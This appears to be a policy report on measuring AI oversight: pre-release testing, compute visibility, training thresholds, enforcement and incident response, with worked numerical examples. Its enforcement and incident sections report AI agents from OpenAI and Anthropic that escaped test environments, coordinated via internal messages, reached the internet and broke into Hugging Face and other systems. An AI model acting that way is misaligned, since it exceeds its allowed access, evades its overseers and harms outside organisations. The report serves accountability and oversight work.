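The date on which a test is published doesn't show whether the test took place before the model's release. AISI and its American counterpart published their pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, almost two weeks after the model came out. Reading AISI's full articles and the safety documents that developers publish with their models would probably narrow the range. Assuming that the developers of the three Chinese models gave no public body early access would also narrow it, by lowering the upper bounds to 73%, 45% and 45%. An assessor who makes this assumption should state it next to the result.

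The choice of models also makes the shares look too high, because a model that nobody tested is less likely to appear in an evaluator's publications. If nine more models came out in the same period without any public test, the lower bound for testing would fall from 9% to 5%, and the upper bound for a published result from 73% to 40%. The list of releases should therefore come from a source independent of testing.

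The assessor should define "adequate time" before starting the count. METR's summaries confirm that it tested three of the eleven models before release, two of them with ten working days of access. Those two would pass a ten-day minimum but not a twenty-day one. A minimum is easy to check but crude, so the assessor should also ask the testers whether they finished the tests they had planned.

Public bodies could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing a few facts about each test: when access began, how many working days it lasted, what kind of access they had, when they told the developer their findings, and whether the developer changed anything before release. They could do this without revealing any of the model's weaknesses.

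## Measuring how much computing power authorities can see

An authority can ask to test a model only if it knows somebody is building it. Code is easy to keep secret, but training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling that people can see from outside. The chips also have few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that researchers could trace at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

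The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips:

*days* = *operations* ÷ (*chips* × *peak operations per day* × *utilisation*)

Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations a day at peak speed. At an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice) of 40%, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 50,000 H100s 29 days. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, the most of any known AI data centre. It could finish the same run in little more than a day.

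### Compute visibility and its bounds

Compute visibility is the share of relevant compute that an authority knows enough about:

*compute visibility* = (compute whose location, operator and use the authority knows) ÷ (estimated total compute)

Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

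Both parts of the fraction, known compute and total compute, are uncertain. The authority's records may be out of date or give only a building's power supply, and chip makers rarely say exactly how many chips they have sold. A measurer should therefore publish a range. The lower bound is the lowest estimate of known compute divided by the highest estimate of the total, and the upper bound is the highest estimate of known compute divided by the lowest estimate of the total.

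Suppose that a country has about 2 million H100-equivalents, but the true number could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 million.

| What the authority knows | Known compute (millions) | Central estimate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.1–1.3 | 60% | 37–87% |
| Location and operator | 0.8–1.0 | 45% | 27–67% |
| Location, operator and use | 0.25–0.35 | 15% | 8–23% |

Only the last row meets the definition. An authority that published the first row as its "visibility" would exaggerate it fourfold.

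The authority also has to match its records site by site. If permits show where 60% of compute is located and customer records show what 50% is used for, the authority could know both for as little as 10% of compute or as much as 50%. Multiplying the two shares to get 30% is valid only if the two sets of records are unrelated, which is unlikely when both cover the biggest companies best.

### How much the public can see

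Epoch AI estimates that its public database of data centres covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database now has 96 sites. In November 2025 it had 13, all in the United States, with about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Much of that increase reflects more searching by Epoch AI's staff, so it doesn't show that companies have become more open. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the coverage as 44% in September. The two-point rise since then is too small to interpret because the interval is 49 points wide.

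The 46% figure measures what the public can see, not what governments know. Governments can demand records that the public never sees, though they may not have done so. The figure also mostly covers the location and size of sites. Even with a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses it or how much of it they use, because the contracts are often secret. Public visibility in the full sense of the definition is therefore lower than 46%, but nobody has estimated how much lower.

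### What each source of information adds

No single source covers location, operator and use.

| Source | Location | Operator | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under training thresholds | Not necessarily | The developer | One declared training run |
| Export licences | At delivery | The buyer | The stated purpose, and some remote users |
| Cloud customer records | Known to the provider | The provider and its customer | Amount rented, but rarely the purpose |
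| Satellite images and power data | Yes | Often | No |
| Chip sales | Rarely | Some large buyers | No |

**Reports under training thresholds** identify developers that have trained a model with more than a set number of operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶, and the EU uses 10²⁵ to identify the general-purpose models with the heaviest duties. These reports leave out smaller training runs and the compute companies use to run their models. They also rely on developers' own calculations.

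**Export licences** record where chips are going and who is buying them. One American rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires applicants to list remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. The buyer must check its customers, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment to confirm what the chips can do. But American licences provide no information about chips that other countries make for themselves. For example, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI estimates the data centre's capacity at roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's.

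**Cloud customer records** are the best evidence of who is using rented chips, since providers bill their customers. A developer can use far more or less compute than it owns. For example, Anthropic rents some of its compute from Google, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts that compute as Anthropic's and not Google DeepMind's. Customer records are much less useful for studying companies that train models on their own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their compute among AI research, other products and outside customers.

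**Satellite images and power data** work best for large sites. Analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But some buildings have no cooling equipment visible from above, and many smaller data centres could together hold a significant amount of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that several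 groups used such images without a baseline assessment of what they can and cannot show.

Companies sometimes disclose power figures themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* converts the total electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so their electricity use is a better indicator of activity than their capacity.

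**Chip sales** mainly help to estimate the denominator. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by the likely price of each type of chip. Its price range for H100s and the similar H200s in 2025 is $22,000 to $30,000, so revenue of $100 billion could mean 3.3 to 4.5 million chips. For Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI's model gave a total of 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia reported.

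Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The data leave out smaller manufacturers, which makes the total too low and estimated visibility too high. They also include chips that buyers have not yet installed or have since retired, which has the opposite effect. Anyone calculating visibility should state whether the denominator is chips sold or chips running.

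### How training thresholds lose their grip

A threshold based on training compute works only if dangerous models need more compute than the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders can badly misjudge which models cross a threshold.

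If better training methods raise efficiency by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability after *t* years is

*compute needed* = *compute needed today* ÷ *g*^*t*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The table shows how much these figures change with the rate.

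| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |

At the sixfold rate, a model that barely meets California's threshold today would have an equally capable successor below the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

The true decline could be slower for small training runs. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly much smaller projects can match their abilities.

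Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He blamed this threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, although California's definition of an incident is also narrow. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Another weakness of compute thresholds, then, is that of two equally dangerous models, they are more likely to cover the one from the less efficient developer.

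#### Why keep thresholds at all

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will need before starting it, but can't test the model until it exists. An authority can also compare the declared figure with records of chips and electricity. A compute threshold can determine which developers must notify the authority, which then decides what to test, so the threshold doesn't have to identify which models are dangerous. For that purpose, including some harmless models is a smaller problem than missing dangerous ones.

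McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis of AI development, but wants rules to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Another option is to count all the compute a company uses. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold for yearly compute could cover such a company even if each of its training runs were small.

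Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed as a basis for limits. It measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. It accounts for better methods, but not for what the model learns in the later stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code. An authority would also need the developer's cooperation to measure it.

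Anyone judging a compute threshold should report the share of frontier models above it, with bounds for those whose compute is undisclosed. If three of ten frontier models are above the threshold, four are below it and three have undisclosed compute, the threshold covers between 30% and 60%. Repeating the calculation every six months would show whether the threshold needs to change.

### Compute inside a country and compute its companies use

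The United States has long restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and its rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence. But companies can use chips without buying them, by renting time in someone else's data centre.

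A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with this remote access. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), says the rule aligns the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

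"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,832 and the limit is about 760 H100s. This is strict by the standards of frontier training, since 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule adds up compute across data centres that work as one system, and also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that served them before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence.

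The invented figures below show why the distinction matters for measurement. Each number is a percentage of the world's compute.

| | Located in A | Located in B | Located in C | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by companies from A | 55 | 0 | 10 | 65 |
| Used by companies from B | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Used by companies from C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total located | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |

If the authority in B knew everything about the data centres on its territory, its visibility would be 100% by location but only 50% by user, because B's companies use twice as much compute as B hosts. C hosts five times as much compute as its companies use, so its authority could hold important information about other countries' developers. Anyone measuring visibility should report both figures, because an authority can inspect buildings on its territory but may have more legal power over companies based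 there.

Many countries can calculate only one of them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), counts 32 countries with data centres suitable for advanced AI development and more than 150 with none. For a country with none, visibility by location is zero divided by zero, so a measurer should record "not applicable" instead of a perfect or failing score. Companies there may still rent compute abroad, most likely from an American or Chinese provider, since providers from those two countries operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

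The new rule should lead suppliers and data centre operators to find out more about their customers' parent companies. How much the US government learns will depend on who applies for licences and how thoroughly it checks the applications. If there is an independent list of the data centres that had to apply by the 90-day deadline, a measurer could count how many did.

### Proposals to verify how companies use their chips

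The hardest thing to establish from outside is what computing power is used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and kind of work. Each company would convert the hours to a common unit, separate research that makes models more capable from everything else, and publish the totals. In one illustration, such research takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown.

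Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to understate their research. They argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That figure comes from analysis, and confirming it would require a trial with auditors and a real company's records. Even 6% can be a lot of compute. Anthropic is spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and 6% of that is about $2.4 billion, more than five times what the company spent in 2023.

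Voluntary reporting has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute and describes plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to the underlying data. If those evaluators could compare the logs with the chips, this would be a first test of the kind of audit Dean and Larsen have in mind.

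A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 66 million, the remaining 6 million, or 8%, were either idle or missing from the logs, and electricity records can help an auditor tell which. Auditors can also check a random sample of the logged jobs, as nuclear inspectors do with declared material.

The chips themselves could provide evidence. A trusted server could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This method requires a secret key in each chip that nobody can copy, and it gives only a rough location. Inspectors could also compare the training run that a developer declared with secure records, kept by the chips, of their calculations. Such records are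 further from practical use because inspectors would have to trust both the hardware and the records, and many chips already in service would need new software or extra equipment.

All these schemes could become less effective as AI abilities require less compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, called Plan A, assumed that developers could safely share better training methods because authorities would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, and Nesov guesses that the strongest took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, monitoring large clusters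 would still cover the most capable models for some time, but the authority would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters each year to keep covering the same abilities.

Companies also object to disclosure because compute figures can reveal their research plans to competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue was important enough to justify it. Disclosure also raises surveillance concerns, because a log that names users and describes their work could let a government monitor how people, including journalists and political opponents, use AI. An authority can reduce both risks by collecting only totals and letting independent auditors examine individual entries on the company's premises, with users' names removed. The authority would then see less directly, and its compute visibility would depend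 partly on how much it could trust the auditors.

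## Measuring enforcement

An authority may know that a company is building a dangerous model, and may even have tested it, but still be unable to make the company change what it is doing. Enforcement requires a legal power and staff to use it, followed by requests for information, investigations, decisions, penalties and finally a change in the company's behavior. A measure of enforcement should record each of these separately, because an authority can be strong at one and have no results at the next.

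The table applies the chain to the European Commission, whose AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The last column covers the Commission's response to the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer.

| Link | Where to find the record | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Statutes | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
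| Staff | Budgets, staff lists | 36 people in the evaluation unit in July |
| Information requests | Press releases, company statements | Sent to both companies, which have replied |
| Investigations | Notices that a case has opened | In preparation, according to press reports |
| Decisions | Published decisions | None |
| Penalties | Published decisions, payment records | None |
| Corrected behaviour | Follow-up checks | No official finding |

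The first two rows need more detail than a yes or a number. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating the model, itself or through appointed experts, and then to ordering the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. But according to the law firm Orrick (2024), the Commission generally cannot inspect premises or interview people under the AI Act, although it can under the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms.

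The European Commission began enforcing the EU AI Act with a team of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By 1 September it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), so the team has roughly one person for each company contacted. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

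### Why the number of fines misleads

Few fines can mean that companies behave well or that nobody is checking. These two invented authorities have the same number of fines:

| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 4 | 100 |
| Violations the authority knows about | 3 | 5 |
| Fines | 2 | 2 |
| Share of violations that led to a fine | 50% | 2% |

Nobody can look up the figure in the first row, but an authority can estimate it by checking a random sample of duties, whether or not it suspects a breach. Suppose eight developers each have 25 duties, 200 in all, and officials check 40 at random and find six breaches. The best estimate is 30 breaches among the 200, although the true number could plausibly be from about 15 to 55.

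An authority may also have issued no fines because the rules are not yet in force. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the absence of fines under these rules is not evidence of how well companies would comply.

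Counting fines can also miss enforcement that takes another form. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over its AI tool Grok, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Under the AI Act, a company can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter without a fine. A good measure would count the binding commitment as a decision and check whether the company kept it.

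### Expected penalty

A company deciding whether to break a rule has to consider how likely punishment is as well as how severe it would be:

*expected penalty* = *chance of being caught and sanctioned* × *size of the penalty*

The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu applies the 3% ceiling to those failures too.

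A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay at most €600 million. If the chance of being caught and sanctioned is 5%, the expected penalty is €30 million. If the chance is 50%, it is €300 million. Suppose the company could earn an extra €100 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. If it cared only about money, it would skip the test at a 5% chance and run it at 50%. It would switch at 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%.

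A violation leads to a sanction only if the authority learns of it, opens a case and decides to impose one. If an authority learns of half of all violations, opens a case on 40% of those and sanctions the company in 25% of those cases, the chance of a sanction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. Doubling a maximum fine of €600 million would raise the expected penalty from €30 million to €60 million. Opening a case on every violation the authority already knows about would raise it to €75 million, without any change in the law.

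The calculation uses the maximum fine, and real fines are usually smaller. The maximum is also based on turnover in the previous financial year, which matters in a fast-growing industry. A company whose turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year would face a maximum of €150 million, not €600 million. But the formula leaves out damage to reputation, lawsuits by victims and orders to withdraw a model, any of which could cost more than the fine.

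### What data protection fines revealed

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. National authorities enforce it, and the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads cases against that company. For Meta, Google, TikTok and several other large technology companies, that country is Ireland.

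By early 2026, Ireland led the EU in the total value of fines and Spain in the number. The Irish authority had imposed about €4 billion, more than half the EU total, in a few dozen cases. The Spanish authority had imposed hundreds more fines than any other, but most were small. Neither ranking shows which country's companies obey the law.

Ireland's enforcement looked different when measured by records of complaints and decisions. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. It also found that Spain's authority, with a smaller budget, had produced ten times as many draft decisions. The Irish authority objected that it resolves many complaints amicably, which leaves no formal decision to count. This is fair, but a settlement is evidence of enforcement only if somebody records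 what the company agreed to change.

The size of a fine can also depend more on who decides than on what the company did. In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Other countries' authorities objected, the board that settles such disputes stepped in, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2022 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board's intervention led to a €1.2 billion fine the next year.

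A measurer should record both the fines imposed and the amount collected, because the two can differ greatly. Ireland had collected less than 1% of its €4 billion in fines by early 2026, mainly because companies were appealing against the largest ones.

Under the AI Act, the Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose models, which, as Christoph notes, avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. But it also means that if the AI Office is short of staff, no other authority in the EU can take over its cases.

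### Three better ratios

**Actions per known violation** is the share of known violations on which an authority took formal action. The measurer should include violations that journalists, researchers or companies revealed, because otherwise an authority could improve its score by not looking for violations. At least one violation is known in the EU. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the AI Act required about a May incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

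An enforcement dataset should record allegations in a separate column from confirmed violations. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). If an authority has acted on two of four confirmed violations and on none of three further allegations, it has acted on 50% of violations if all three allegations are false and 29% if all three are true.

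**Time from violation to decision** has to include cases that are still open, because leaving out the slowest cases makes an authority look faster than it is. Suppose an authority closed two cases after 200 and 300 days, and three others have been open for 400, 700 and 900 days. The closed cases average 250 days, but the median for all five, the time by which half the cases are finished, is more than 400 days.

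**The share of orders obeyed** should count an order as obeyed or disobeyed only if someone has checked. If an authority issued ten orders, confirmed that companies obeyed six and disobeyed one, and never checked the other three, the share is between 60% and 90%. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed a problem, or have shut down one model and switched to another. A provider may therefore obey an order about one model without making the next one safer. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problems, which would also be easier to check than a general promise to improve.

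### The EU's first cases and the research exemption

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal violations that companies do not report. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about the break-ins, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, but the Commission has confirmed only the requests.

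A decision could take much longer. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, by which time the models involved may be long out of use.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins, since they happened during tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an exemption under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption is meant to support innovation and respect freedom of science, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so it is unclear how its powers apply to unreleased models.

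The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which may not include agents that got out by accident.

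The Commission's position makes more sense for safety, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The EU's courts will have to decide whether the text supports that position. Until they do, a measurer should calculate actions per known violation twice, once counting the break-ins as violations and once without them.

### California, China, South Korea and Japan

California acted faster, using a different law. On 16 November 2026, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, making the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any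 profits from them. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

The suit counts as an action but not yet as a decision. It also shows why a measure of enforcement should include cases brought under laws other than AI laws. SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the break-in, so a table of penalties under that law would leave out the most important enforcement case in the state. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the profits Bonta wants OpenAI to give up could be far larger.

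Chinese regulators report many more actions. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. This is good evidence that officials can get products taken down, but weaker evidence that they control frontier developers. A small face-swapping app and a leading model each add one to the total, and the regulator did not say how many violations it had missed.

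South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Even with a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is about $10,000, which would not influence a company that spends billions on computing power. Japan's law has no penalties for companies, so its expected fine is zero however closely officials watch. A measurer could instead record how often the government requests information or discloses noncompliance, and how companies respond.

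### Company auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 have no legal duty to do so. The expected fine for missing the deadline is zero unless another law applies. For example, a company that made false claims about its auditor could face a charge similar to one in Bonta's suit, which alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive.

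All six companies could meet the deadline without much changing. A measurer should record what each auditor may see, who can dismiss the auditor, and whether serious findings go to the government or stay inside the company.

The last thing to measure is whether companies fix the problems auditors find. Suppose the six auditors report 60 problems and the companies say they have fixed 54, or 90%. The auditors then recheck 20 of those 54, chosen at random, and confirm that 15 were fixed. If the same 75% rate holds for the rest, the companies have fixed about 40 of the 60 problems, or two-thirds.

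### The case for cooperation

Some regulators think they can achieve more by talking to companies than by punishing them. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risks and safeguards with providers, its "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. Companies know more about their models than any official does, and they may share problems more freely if they do not expect a fine. Dialogue can also lead a company to change a safeguard within weeks, while a contested decision takes years.

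Dialogue also has critics. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has written that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the law, wants fines large enough to deter. The research on treaties also found that agreements with enforcement had better results, though most of those treaties bind states, not companies.

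The AI Office could largely settle whether its dialogues lead companies to fix problems by keeping a dated list of the problems it raised, the changes it asked for, and the changes its staff confirmed. It would also need to track similar problems it did not raise, because companies fix some problems anyway. For example, if companies fixed 28 of 40 problems that officials raised (70%) and 8 of 20 similar problems that officials did not raise (40%), this would suggest that dialogue increased the rate of fixes by 30 percentage points. Officials may choose to raise the problems that are easiest to fix, so they should select some of the problems they raise at random.

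The same list could show whether dialogue works because the AI Office can fine companies. The office held dialogues for a year before it gained that power in August 2026, and has continued them since. If companies now fix a larger share of the problems it raises, and fix them sooner, the threat of a fine is one likely reason. The summer's break-ins are another, since they gave every developer a reason to improve its safeguards at about the same time. To separate the two, the office could compare safeguards against break-ins with duties the break-ins did not affect, such as publishing training data summaries.

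## Measuring incident response

Enforcement can take years, but an AI agent that escapes its test environment can do damage within hours. To measure how well companies and authorities respond to an incident, an assessor has to record who took each step and when.

| Step | The step is complete when |
|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody recognises that something is wrong |
| Notification | The responsible authority and the people at risk know about it |
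| Containment | The harmful activity has stopped and does not resume |
| Investigation | Somebody has established what happened and why |
| Correction | The company has fixed the cause and somebody has tested the fix |
| Sharing the lesson | Others who face the same danger know how to prevent it |

Naming who acted matters as much as the dates, because companies may handle an incident well without any help from a public authority.

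### The 7-1-7 target

Public health officials already use a clock like this. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed that countries detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the health authorities within one day of detection, and complete an early response within seven days of notification. The harm from delay was already well known. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study in Thailand, recounts that doctors in West Africa misdiagnosed Ebola for months after the 2013 outbreak began, and that more than 11,000 people died. WHO included the 7-1-7 target in its programme of work in 2025.

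The 7-1-7 target defines "early response" as seven actions, so a government can't meet it just by announcing a task force. The actions include a first investigation and an analysis of how the disease is spreading, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study in Cambodia.

In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) measured 41 past events in five countries against that target.

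| Target | Share of events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% |
| All three | 27% |

The shares of events that met each of the three targets average 58%, more than twice the share that met all three. Anyone adapting the clock to AI should therefore also report the share that met all three, because fast detection achieves little if nobody then acts.

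Several of the researchers work for Resolve to Save Lives, the organisation Frieden leads, so they had a stake in showing that the target was useful. The study shows how countries performed but not whether using the target made them faster. WHO staff Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023) still welcomed the target in *7-1-7* because they thought it complemented WHO's reviews of past emergencies by letting officials find and correct delays quickly.

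Measures of detection time leave out outbreaks that nobody notices. Suppose a country has ten outbreaks, detects six within a week and two later, and misses the other two. It will report that it detected 75% on time, although the true share is 60%. AI incidents have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because sick people go to a doctor, while a misbehaving agent may leave only a line in a log.

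### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dates of the July 2026 break-in come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A dash marks a missing date.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Nobody | OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal system |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Staff noticed unusual activity after an outage and opened a security incident |
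| 6 July | OpenAI | Staff brought a rebuilt system online, but agents reached the internet two days later |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Week of 13 July, exact day – | Hugging Face | The company detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| –, by 16 July | Hugging Face | The company told law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company told the public, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
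| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert led staff to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the break-in and contacted Hugging Face |
| – | OpenAI | The company told law enforcement and other authorities |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company told the public that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | Staff shut down the internal models involved, finding one last version on 29 July |
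| 29 July–16 August | METR and Redwood Research | Outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour |
| 26 August | METR | The researchers published their findings |

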